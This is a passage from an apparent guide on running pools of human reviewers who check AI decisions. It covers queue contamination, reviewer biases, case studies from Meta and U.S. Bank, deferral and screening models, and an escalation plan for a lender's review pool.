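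In a later statement, *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. It also describes a further stage of review, with more context and expertise, for a limited subset of cases.

Reviewing in stages reserves scarce experts for the cases that need them most, so the company doesn't have to find a psychologist for every flagged conversation. But if a reviewer at an earlier stage wrongly dismisses a threat, the experts may never see it, so an organisation with this design should also send them a random sample of dismissed cases.

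## How cases, staff and habits cross between queues

A dedicated pool protects high-risk cases only while the organisation keeps it separate in practice. Cross-queue contamination, where one queue harms the review of another, can happen in four ways.

First, some cases go to the wrong queue. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are high-risk, and the sorting software misplaces 2% of each kind. Sixteen routine cases then join the high-risk queue, where they waste some of the reviewers' time. Only four high-risk cases join the routine queue, but a reviewer there may spend two minutes on a file that needs fifteen.

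Staff can also cross in either direction. A manager with a backlog of bulk work may borrow reviewers from the high-risk pool, especially if they look idle. In the earlier example, if one of the three dedicated reviewers leaves, the mean wait for high-risk cases rises from 1.2 to 10.7 minutes. A manager may instead lend bulk reviewers to the high-risk pool, which shortens the queue but lets people decide cases they haven't learned to judge.

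Reviewers can carry habits from one queue to another. A reviewer who has spent the morning approving routine cases may keep approving at the same speed when the cases become more serious.

Finally, an organisation may use labels from one queue to train a model or set a threshold for another. In a bulk queue, "approved" may mean only that nobody objected within a few seconds. Wrong labels can also spread automatically. Meta's Media Matching Service removes images that match ones its reviewers have marked as breaking the rules, according to the *H2 2023 Transparency Report* of the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions. One reviewer's mistake can therefore remove the same harmless image wherever people post it. The Board wanted Meta to reassess the service's stored images after successful appeals.

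Contamination can look like overload because both lead to late or hurried reviews. To tell them apart, an organisation can check whether the harm would remain if its total workload stayed the same. Lending out one of the three reviewers was contamination because high-risk applicants waited longer even though no new cases arrived and nobody left the organisation. If cases double in every queue and each pool keeps its own staff, the harm comes from overload. The organisation can address contamination by returning the reviewer, but overload requires more reviewers or fewer cases.

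### How mixing changes the error rate

Suppose 10% of the AI outputs in 200 high-risk cases are wrong, and 0.5% in 800 routine cases, which makes 20 errors in one queue and four in the other. If the organisation merges the queues, the combined queue has 24 errors in 1,000 cases, or 2.4%. Reviewers who used to handle only high-risk cases met an error in about one case in ten. They now meet one in about every 42 cases, although the high-risk outputs are no more accurate.

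The combined figure can mislead managers. If outputs may skip review when their error rate is below 3%, the merged queue qualifies, so its high-risk cases may skip review too. Average review times can also mislead. If routine cases need two minutes and high-risk cases need fifteen, the average is 4.6 minutes. A target based on that average would give routine cases more time than they need and high-risk cases less than a third of what they need.

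Mixing may also make reviewers miss more errors if it makes errors rarer in their queue. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and describes it as hard to reduce.

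Much of the effect comes from a change in how much evidence people want before they report a target. In the signal detection terms used earlier, their threshold rises. Some of this is reasonable, because a doubtful sign is more likely to be a false alarm when real errors are rare. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and a missed error is *k* times as bad as a wrong override, the best threshold is

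threshold = ln[(1 − *p*) / (*kp*)] / sensitivity

Take a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who considers a missed error ten times as bad as a wrong override. Her best threshold is −0.05 in the separate high-risk queue and 0.70 in the merged one. If she can't tell the two kinds of case apart, the results are:

| | Separate queues | Merged queue |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk errors caught, out of 20 | 17 | 12 |
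| Routine errors caught, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 36 | 43 |

The reviewer is just as skilled and careful in the merged queue, but she does worse because she no longer knows which cases are more likely to be wrong.

This calculation probably overstates the harm where reviewers can see what kind of case they have. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Adding frequent targets to the search did not help people find the rare ones, which suggests that people may form a separate expectation for each kind of target. A reviewer who knows that a file is high-risk might therefore stay alert to errors in it even among many routine files.

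DWP's blinding counteracts this. The random low-risk requests in its queue make fraud a smaller share of the cases, which may lead reviewers to miss more of it. That could still be worthwhile, since a reviewer who expects fraud may refuse honest claimants, but the department would have to measure both kinds of mistake to know.

Rarity can also affect judgement in the opposite direction. Levari and colleagues found that people became more willing to report a target as targets grew rarer, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. A fraud reviewer who meets few real frauds might similarly start to mistake untidy but honest files for fraud. The direction of the shift depends partly on whether people are told after each decision if they were right, and most reviewers seldom are. An organisation that merges two queues should therefore check for wrong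 overrides as well as missed errors.

A change of threshold may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to wandering attention. If the same is true of reviewers, telling them which cases are high-risk will help less than the calculation suggests. All these experiments also use images, and a reviewer with a list of documents to check may be less affected than someone scanning for a shape.

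### What reviewers carry over from earlier cases

Expectations formed in one set of cases can carry over to another. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study, people judged images of skin lesions. The share of diseased images in one block, and the feedback people received on it, affected their decisions in the next. Radiologists face a similar change when they move from breast screening, where perhaps 0.5% of images show cancer, to patients whose first screening was marked as suspicious.

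A reviewer who moves from a bulk queue to a high-risk one might need time to adjust. Inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback was the only one of Wolfe's seven attempts that improved detection. An organisation could similarly start each turn on the high-risk queue with a few seeded errors and immediate feedback. But the bursts also increased false alarms, so seeding errors this way might lead reviewers to make more wrong overrides.

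Laboratory studies have long found that people are slower and less accurate just after switching between simple tasks. These tasks usually take about a second, so the findings are weak evidence about a reviewer who changes queues at lunchtime. They are stronger evidence against a shared queue that alternates between loan refusals and fraud flags from one file to the next.

Even the previous case alone can influence a decision. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied American asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. After deciding one way, all three groups tended to decide the next case the other way, for reasons unrelated to its merits. Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after one result a different one is due.

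Their model compares the decision-maker to someone who draws balls from a small urn without putting them back. Suppose a judge imagines ten applicants, of whom five deserve asylum. After she approves one, she believes four of the remaining nine deserve it, so she starts the next file expecting a 44% chance that the applicant does, instead of 50%. The weaker the evidence in that file, the more this expectation affects her decision.

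The asylum courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges heard them in order of arrival, so one applicant's claim should not predict the next decision. In their preliminary 2014 draft, Chen and colleagues estimated that the gambler's fallacy reversed up to 2% of asylum decisions. The loan officers, experienced bankers in India, reviewed real applications in random order as part of an experiment. Among those who earned a flat rate and approved a moderate share of loans, the fallacy reversed up to 9% of decisions. The effect was smaller when officers had stronger incentives for accuracy. It was also smaller when they spent longer on a file, which is another reason to worry about hurried review.

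An organisation can estimate the size of the effect from its own records if cases arrive in random order. Let *a* be a reviewer's usual approval rate, and β the change in the probability of approval when the previous decision was an approval. The share of decisions reversed is then

2|β|*a*(1 − *a*)

If an approval makes the next one five percentage points less likely, it changes 2.5% of decisions for a reviewer who approves half the cases, but about 0.5% for one who approves 95%. The effect would probably be small in most AI review queues, because reviewers there approve nearly everything.

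After a run of routine approvals, the gambler's fallacy makes a reviewer more likely to reject the next case, whereas people usually worry that the reviewer will approve out of habit. Asylum judges showed the effect more strongly when consecutive cases were similar, so placing routine files between high-risk ones might weaken it. The study is good evidence that the order of cases matters, but not that separate queues would make decisions fairer.

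Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out another explanation, a contrast effect, in which a case looks worse because the one before it was very good. This would be more of a problem for a mixed queue, where an ordinary high-risk file might look suspicious only because it followed several spotless routine ones.

### Patients in the wrong ward

Hospitals provide some of the closest field evidence on misplaced cases. A hospital may put patients in another specialty's ward when their own specialty's beds are full. *Capacity Pooling in Hospitals* (Song, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effect of this practice.

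Simply comparing patients who were moved with those who were not would be unreliable, because staff may choose healthier or sicker patients to move. The study therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects where a patient goes but has no other connection with how the patient fares. Researchers can then compare patients who were placed differently for reasons unrelated to their health.

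The misplaced patients stayed in hospital 23% longer and were more likely to return within a month, according to *Management Science Study Key Takeaways* from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. The data came from one large teaching hospital in the north-eastern United States. The study found no significant effect on deaths in hospital or on calls for the emergency response team, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Capacity pooling in hospitals*.

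The longer stays had more to do with distance from the specialty's home ward than with nurses' lack of specialist experience, plausibly because doctors had further to walk and saw those patients less often. For reviewer pools, this suggests that training borrowed staff may not be enough. A reviewer who takes a high-risk case from another office may know the rules but have nobody nearby to ask about an odd document.

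Misrouting could do more harm in a review pool than in this hospital, because a high-risk case in a bulk queue may never reach a qualified reviewer, while a misplaced patient may still see the right doctors, only less conveniently. Distance should matter less in a review pool, though, if reviewers can reach their colleagues easily, since they can open a case file from any desk.

### Meta's cross-check programme

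Two of Meta's review queues competed for the same reviewers. Meta's cross-check programme gives some posts extra human review before the company removes them for breaking its rules. One queue held posts by listed people and organisations, including politicians, media organisations and business partners. An algorithm filled the other with posts, from any user, that Meta might have flagged by mistake. The Oversight Board examined both queues in its 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*.

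The same regional teams carried out the first extra review for both queues, alongside other work. Meta guaranteed a review to listed users, so the teams reviewed those users' posts first and spent any remaining time on posts selected by the algorithm. If nobody reviewed an algorithm-selected post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. Reviewers found that 70% to 80% of the algorithm-selected posts they did reach broke no rule. The posts they didn't reach may have been weaker candidates, since the algorithm ranked them lower, but the Board thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly penalising a significant number of them.

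Listed users also waited more than five days on average for a final decision, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. Here the delay harmed other people, because the posts stayed online in the meantime. In one case, a famous footballer posted intimate images without the other person's consent. The images stayed up for over a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog, and received 56 million views across Facebook and Instagram.

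The Board found that demand persistently exceeded the reviewers Meta provided, so overload was part of the problem, along with the priority for listed users. Suppose the regional teams have 100 hours, listed posts need 90 and the algorithm's posts need 40, so the teams are 30 hours short under any rule. If the two queues shared the shortage in proportion to need, the algorithm's queue would lose about nine hours of review. Under Meta's rule it loses all 30, so the other 21 hours are the result of contamination. Returning those hours would make listed posts wait longer, and some of those posts do break the rules. Separating queues can therefore shift harm from one group to another unless the organisation also adds staff.

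A further problem was that contracted reviewers made some of the decisions without the same training or access to tools as Meta's employees. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so it is unclear how much this affected the decisions.

The Board recommended that Meta separate posts that matter for human rights from those that matter for its business, either by putting them in separate queues or by prioritising them differently. Some reviewers can apply every rule and exception, and the Board suggested reserving part of their time for posts the algorithm selects. It told Meta not to run the programme with a backlog, and not to shorten the queue by having the algorithm select fewer posts.

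Meta accepted 11 of the Board's 32 numbered recommendations in full and 15 in part, declined five and said it would assess one. It agreed to separate the two kinds of user where possible, but argued that the line between them isn't always clear. A newspaper, for example, can be both a business partner and a source of important news. Meta said it would explore training reviewers at every level to apply the full rules, but it did not promise to reserve time.

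By mid-2023, Meta reported that it had cleared the queue for listed users and cut resolution time by 96% for 90% of the jobs created in the first half of the year, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. This ended the overload, at least for a time, but the two groups still shared reviewers.

In late 2024, Meta began a large expansion of cross-check and moved its regional experts to strengthen the final stage of review, which left the second stage weaker. In its report on the second half of that year, Meta acknowledged it could no longer guarantee that second-stage reviewers were equipped to apply context and exceptions. The experts also no longer had time to look regularly for people who should be on the list. Meta downgraded its commitment to separate the two kinds of user to "assessing feasibility" and said it would wait until the programme had stabilised.

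Meta later invested in a different system, in which several people review the same post. Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says Meta's most specialised reviewers still handle highly sensitive content, such as journalism and activism.

### Measuring contamination

None of these studies measured how mixing queues affects the accuracy of people who review high-risk AI decisions. The size of the effect in such a pool is therefore uncertain, and an organisation needs figures of its own:

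| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk cases misrouted | High-risk cases in other queues ÷ all high-risk cases | Somebody has to find them first |
| Dedicated hours spent elsewhere | Hours that dedicated reviewers give to other queues ÷ their scheduled high-risk hours | Treats quiet and busy hours alike |
| High-risk cases decided by outsiders | High-risk cases decided by people outside the pool ÷ all high-risk cases decided | Treats trained reserves and novices alike |
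| Change in review time | Mean time on the first ten high-risk cases after a switch − the same reviewer's usual mean | A faster review isn't always a worse one |
| Change in catch rate | Share of seeded errors caught after a switch − share caught at other times | Needs many seeded cases |

Misrouted cases are hard to find because they are rare in the queue where they end up. In the earlier example, the routine queue contains 788 cases, four of them high-risk. If an expert checks a random 200, there is about a 31% chance of finding none of the four. The rate of misrouted high-risk cases should also be calculated as a share of high-risk cases, not of all cases. If the software had misplaced 10% of high-risk cases and no routine ones, 20 people would have lost a proper review, but only 2% of all cases would have been misrouted.

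Suppose the three dedicated reviewers work a combined 24 hours a day and spend eight of those hours on other queues. The second measure is 33% whether one reviewer worked on other queues all day or all three helped only when no high-risk case was waiting. The first arrangement lengthens waits for high-risk cases much more. Recording how many high-risk cases were waiting each time a reviewer moved to another queue would distinguish the two.

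The share of cases that outsiders decide is easy to calculate from a log, but it doesn't measure how well they decide them. Their decisions may look better than they should if outsiders get the simplest files, or worse if they take over only in a rush. Giving outsiders and regular staff comparable seeded cases at the same pace avoids both problems.

Catch rates after a switch come closest to measuring the harm. An organisation needs about 200 seeded errors soon after switches and another 200 at other times to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%. Most pools would have to combine results from several reviewers and collect them over months. They should also include seeded correct outputs, because a reviewer who arrives from a fraud queue might object too often instead of too rarely.

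Managers tend to move staff on busy days, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of switching with those of overload. In a fairer test, the organisation would choose at random which reviewers switch on a given day and keep each person's pace and total workload the same. It should also test the reviewers who stay in place, since they may have to answer newcomers' questions or take the hardest files. *The Spillover Effects of Capacity Pooling in Hospitals* (Lim, Song and Yang, 2024) makes the same distinction, looking separately at patients who were in the right ward while the hospital placed others in the wrong one.

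## What to do when cases exceed capacity

When a pool has more cases than it can properly check, somebody bears the cost. If managers do nothing, reviewers tend to hurry, and the cost falls on the people whose errors they miss. A manager who plans ahead can combine several other responses:

| Response | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Hold cases until someone reviews them | People waiting for a decision |
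| Slow or stop the AI system | The organisation, and people who wanted its service |
| Add trained staff | The organisation |
| Send fewer cases to review | People harmed by errors in the cases left out |
| Screen cases by machine first | The owner of the AI system, which has to redo rejected work |
| Let waiting cases through unreviewed | People harmed by errors in those cases |

An organisation with more cases than it can review has a reason to send fewer to review or let them through unchecked. People who wait too long complain, and managers can count the complaints. But someone harmed by an unreviewed error may never learn that nobody checked the case, so the harm won't show in the organisation's figures.

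New staff help with the current backlog only if they are already trained, and borrowing trained reviewers from another queue can harm that queue. Hiring may also delay overload for less time than managers expect. Naito calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling a pool's capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. An organisation that controls its own caseload can avoid such growth if it is willing to slow the AI system.

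### When the time limit runs out

Many queues have a time limit, after which the software either blocks the AI's output or approves it. In an overloaded pool, this default determines the outcome of a large share of cases. If 180 cases arrive per hour and reviewers can properly check 100, the software eventually applies the default to the other 80.

If the default is approval, anyone who floods the queue, even by accident, can get outputs past review. Blocking prevents that, but it isn't always safer. A company can usually survive a late purchase, while a family may go without food if software blocks an emergency benefit payment. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *A* the harm from acting on a wrong output, and *B* the harm from failing to act on a correct one. Blocking is better if

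*pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*

If 2% of outputs are wrong, blocking is justified only if a wrong action is more than 49 times as harmful as a missed correct one.

The default for unreviewed cases is clearer when it states what happens to the person, such as "the application stays open until a reviewer decides it". The words "blocked" and "approved" can mislead, because the AI's output may itself be a refusal. If the AI refuses a loan and the software approves that output without review, the applicant doesn't get the loan.

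### Admitting cases according to the queue

Social media companies can't have people review every post, so they commonly send reviewers only the posts for which the AI system's confidence is below a fixed threshold. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes an algorithm called BACID that also accounts for how much harm an error would do and how many posts are already waiting for review.

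Suppose a platform has two kinds of doubtful post. A mild insult is equally likely to do 0.1 units of harm or 0.1 units of good per hour. A post with medical advice has a 95% chance of doing one unit of good per hour and a 5% chance of doing ten units of harm. With fixed confidence thresholds, the insults go to reviewers because the AI rates them 50% likely to be harmful, while the medical posts stay up unreviewed because it rates them 95% likely to be harmless. But the expected loss from keeping a medical post is 0.5 units per hour, ten times the 0.05 for an insult.

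BACID works as follows:

1. The AI keeps or removes the post, whichever has the lower expected loss. Let *r* be that loss per hour.
2. The algorithm multiplies *r* by ℓ, the number of hours for which the post matters. This gives the expected loss if nobody reviews it.
3. It counts *Q*, the posts of the same kind already waiting, as an estimate of the delay that one more post would cause.
4. It sends the post to review if β*r*ℓ ≥ *Q*, where β is a weight that the platform sets. A higher β sends more posts to review and makes the queues longer.
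5. The next review goes to the kind of post for which queue length multiplied by review speed is greatest, starting with the oldest.

If both kinds of post matter for 100 hours and β is 0.2, an insult goes to review only when at most one other insult is waiting. A medical post goes to review as long as at most ten others are waiting. Reviewers therefore see some insults on quiet days, when fixed thresholds could leave them idle, and the queue stops growing on busy days, when fixed thresholds would keep adding to it.

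Lykouris and Weng also show why the two simplest policies fail. Suppose one post arrives per minute and the only reviewer needs two minutes per post on average. If the AI decides everything, the reviewer sits idle. If every post goes to review, the queue grows until most posts no longer matter by the time the reviewer reaches them. In a simulation where the number of reviewers switched between nine and two, BACID stayed close to the theoretical benchmark. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that used arrival rates and staffing known in advance but not the current queue.

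An AI system that learns from reviewers' decisions learns nothing about posts they never see. In one example, 95% of videos were harmful, but the queue of text posts was always longer, so reviewers never reached a video and the AI left them all up. Lykouris and Weng solve this by reserving one place in the queue for a post the AI can learn from.

BACID assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so it can't show what happens when they hurry. It also minimises total loss, so someone with a low-priority case may never get a reviewer. That may be acceptable for posts, but where the law requires a person to decide every refusal, an organisation can use such a rule only to order the queue, not to leave cases out. A short queue can also hide a shortage of staff. In the example, the queue never holds more than 11 medical posts, whether the platform employs 20 reviewers or two. Managers would have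 to track the expected loss from the posts left out to notice the shortage.

### An AI judge before the reviewers

An organisation can have a second AI system check outputs before people do, instead of leaving cases out of review. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models such a system, called a "judge". AI workers produce outputs, and each output goes either to the judge or straight to human reviewers. The judge can send an output back to be redone, but only a person can give final approval.

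A false acceptance wastes the judge's time and leaves reviewers with a wrong output to catch. A false rejection makes the AI workers redo something that was already correct. Let α be the share of outputs that are wrong, *f* the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects, and *g* the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The share that passes the judge is

*p* = (1 − α)(1 − *f*) + α*g*

Suppose α is 20%, *f* is 10% and *g* is 25%. The judge then passes 77% of outputs, and about 6.5% of those are wrong, compared with 20% before screening. Let *N* be the number of outputs the AI workers can produce per hour, *J* the number the judge can check, and *H* the number people can review. If there is always more work waiting and *J* is smaller than *N*, the best policy has four regimes:

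- If *H* is below *pJ*, every output should go through the judge.
- From there up to *N* − (1 − *p*)*J*, the judge should work at full capacity, and the remaining outputs should go straight to people.
- From there up to *N*, the organisation should use the judge less, even though it has time to spare.
- Above *N*, every output should bypass the judge.

With *N* at 100 and *J* at 60, the boundaries are about 46, 86 and 100 human reviews per hour. The number of correct outputs that people approve per hour is then:

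| Human reviews possible per hour | Without the judge | Judge used as much as possible | Best use of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32.0 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 70 | 56.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| 90 | 72.0 | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 80.0 |

The judge helps most when people are scarce, because it reduces the time they spend on wrong outputs. When the AI workers are the bottleneck, false rejections take up AI time that could have gone to new cases, so heavy screening lowers the total number of cases completed. AI workers usually aren't the bottleneck when a reviewer pool is overloaded, since computing capacity is easier to add than people. They are more likely to be if each output takes an AI agent hours to produce.

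The bottleneck also determines which tasks should get the judge's limited time. Suppose the judge is strict on one kind of task, where it rejects 30% of correct outputs and accepts 5% of wrong ones. On another it is lenient, with rates of 2% and 50%. If 20% of outputs are wrong in both, 100 outputs of each kind give:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs sent back | 24 | about 2 |
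| Wrong outputs sent back | 19 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs passed to people | 1 | 10 |

When human reviewers are scarce, the strict judge's tasks should have priority, because nearly everything that reaches a reviewer is correct. The lenient judge's tasks should come first when AI workers are scarce, since that judge wastes far less of their work. Lin and Zhang find that between these extremes, a mix of both kinds of task can produce more than either kind alone.

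The model assumes that human reviewers catch every remaining error. Real reviewers may miss a larger share once the judge has made errors rarer, so an organisation should test reviewers and judge together. The model also fits tasks like redrafting a rejected letter better than tasks like deciding a loan application. If an AI system keeps deciding the same application until the judge accepts the answer, that answer may contain an error that the judge can't detect.

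### A cap on total review time

Patent offices, courts and scientific journals have less control over how many cases they receive because anyone can submit. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and the trade press linked the rise to AI drafting. Naito proposes that such institutions set a fixed limit on total review time, for example 100 hours a week. Reviewers would carry unfinished work over to the next week instead of rushing it.

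Naito describes a system that puts the burden of excess submissions on the people who make them. Each person with a verified identity gets an allowance, and software scores each submission by features it can count, such as pages and patent claims. Anyone who exceeds the allowance or the score limit has to wait at an office before the submission can join the queue. With a base wait of two hours, a submission at four times the score limit would require an eight-hour wait. Nobody has to judge the content to apply this rule, and someone who copies a submission 1,000 times has to wait 1,000 times. Naito offers the waiting only as proof that such a burden is possible, and suggests that institutions start with limits per person and a cap on review time.

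Review time never exceeds the cap, however many submissions arrive and however badly the score estimates their difficulty, because reviewers stop when the hours run out. The cap doesn't ensure careful review, which depends on a separate rule that a case counts as finished only after a proper check. It also doesn't limit the backlog. If demand grows by 30% a year and capacity stays the same, an institution that can admit everything today could admit only about 7% of submissions in ten years without a growing backlog.

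The charge works best against bulk submissions of little value. In Naito's example, only a base wait of more than 166 hours would deter someone who expects to gain 10,000 from a submission and pays a helper 30 an hour to wait. Even a short wait would be hard on people with disabilities, long journeys or low incomes. Naito acknowledges this and proposes waivers for hardship.

A benefits office or lender should not copy this way of sharing the burden, because its case volume comes largely from its own AI system and the claimant has submitted only one request. The cap could still be useful if the department that runs the AI bore the burden, so that the system stopped producing decisions when the week's review hours ran out.

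### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank used software to flag transactions that might involve money laundering. Investigators then decided whether to report them to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. In February 2018, US authorities penalised the bank, partly because it had capped alerts at the number its staff could handle.

The *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, describes how the limits worked. One tool scored transactions by how unusual they were, and the bank reviewed a fixed number of the resulting alerts each month. It cut this number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew. Another tool applied 22 rules, and the bank capped the alerts from the six that usually produced the most. The bank had only 25 to 30 investigators for much of this period.

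The bank knew it was missing reportable activity because it tested some alerts just below the cut-off. By October 2009, staff had investigated 47 such alerts that year, and 17 (36%) led to a report. In November 2011, an employee told the bank's anti-money-laundering officer that the rate over the past year had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives an overall average of 50%.

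Staff wanted to lower the cut-offs but didn't have enough investigators. In April 2012, the bank stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, the reason was that most of the customers concerned would later cross the cut-off anyway, but fewer than half did in the small sample behind this claim. When a new officer ordered an end to the cap on scored alerts, staff replaced it in 2013 with a score threshold chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The new rule appeared to be based on risk, but the number of reviews stayed roughly the same.

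The bank later re-examined six-month periods of past transactions, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports. FinCEN traces 1,528 of those reports to the limits on alerts. Only about 9% of the extra alerts led to a report, a much lower share than in the earlier tests. One likely reason is that the tests covered only alerts close to the cut-off, while the later review went further and included money transfers the bank had never monitored. The rate near the cut-off shows whether it is worth reviewing a few more cases. Estimating everything a pool misses requires a random sample of all the unreviewed cases.

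The penalties came to $613 million, according to U.S. Bancorp's *Form 8-K* (2018). They covered the caps as well as other failures, including the unmonitored transfers and a customer whose suspicious activity the bank had not reported.

BACID also sends fewer cases to review when staff are scarce, so adjusting referrals to staffing isn't wrong in itself. One difference is that BACID ranks cases by expected loss, whereas one U.S. Bank rule suppressed new alerts on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three of the bank's rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

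A more important difference is that BACID treats the number of reviewers as fixed, while the bank could choose how many to employ. The law required the bank to report suspicious transactions, and its own tests showed that more investigators would find more of them. By 2018 it employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, compared with 32 investigators in 2012. An organisation can use an admission rule to justify how it allocates scarce review time, but not to justify leaving that time scarce for years.

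The 2013 threshold shows that nobody can tell from a rule's form whether it is justified. The organisation has to keep testing the cases it leaves out of review, and add staff or slow the system if it finds too many errors. Someone outside the organisation should also see the results. In its civil complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to order the bank to meet FinCEN annually for two years, explain why its resources were sufficient, and identify the independent tests of its alert system. Regulators could reasonably ask the same of organisations with reviewer pools.

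### An escalation plan for one pool

Suppose a lender's AI system drafts decisions on small emergency loans while applicants wait online. A pool of ten reviewers checks all draft refusals and any draft approvals for people who may struggle to repay. The other approvals, about 600 a day, take effect without review. A proper check takes six minutes, and the lender wants 95% of reviews to start within ten minutes. For this pool, the earlier calculations gave a warning level of ten waiting cases and an action level of 17.

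| Level | Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10 cases waiting | Find the cause, postpone meetings and put two trained reserves on standby | Shift manager |
| Action | 17 cases waiting, or review times or catch rates on seeded cases below their limits | The reserves start reviewing | Automatic |
| Stop | 34 cases waiting | The lender stops taking applications | Automatic, but the shift manager or any reviewer may do it earlier |
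| Restart | Fewer than 10 cases waiting, and the cause known | Applications reopen | Head of risk, who has no sales target |

With two reserves, the pool has 12 reviewers and can review 120 cases an hour. The backlog shrinks by ten an hour if 110 cases arrive each hour, but if 140 arrive, it grows by 20 an hour and reaches 34 after about 50 minutes. A new applicant would then wait 17 minutes. If the lender stops taking applications at that point, the reviewers can reach the last waiting case in about the same time, but the lender loses some business and some applicants may turn to a more expensive lender.

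If reviewers don't reach an application by closing time, it stays open and is reviewed first the next morning. The lender tells the applicant about the delay, and the system doesn't send a refusal or pay out a loan in the meantime. During a rush, nobody may change the criteria for sending cases to review, because a manager could then clear the queue by moving the cut-off.

At each trigger, the software records the backlog, the arrival rate, the number of reviewers on duty and their review times. The shift manager adds the cause, what people did and how many applicants the lender turned away. The log also includes the name of anyone who rejected a request for more staff and their reasons, so that nobody can invent different reasons later.

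Each day, the lender also sends 50 of the 600 unreviewed approvals to the pool. It picks 30 at random and 20 from just below the cut-off for review, and mixes them with ordinary cases so that reviewers can't tell them apart. This takes five hours of review time a day. The approvals still count as automated decisions because, under the UK regulator's draft guidance, spot checks don't count as a substitute for review. If a reviewer finds that someone can't afford a loan, the lender lets the borrower return the money without charge or agrees to lower repayments.

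After ten working days, the random sample contains 300 approvals. If six are wrong, the best estimate is that 120 of the 6,000 unreviewed approvals were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55 to 260. Even if the sample contained no errors, about 60 of the unreviewed approvals could still be wrong.

The other sample contains 200 approvals from just below the cut-off. If 30 of them are wrong, reviewing such cases would take about 40 minutes for each bad loan found. If the head of risk decides that preventing an unaffordable loan is worth 40 minutes, the lender has to move the cut-off. Adding 60 cases a day this way would require six more hours of review time a day, which the lender must find first.
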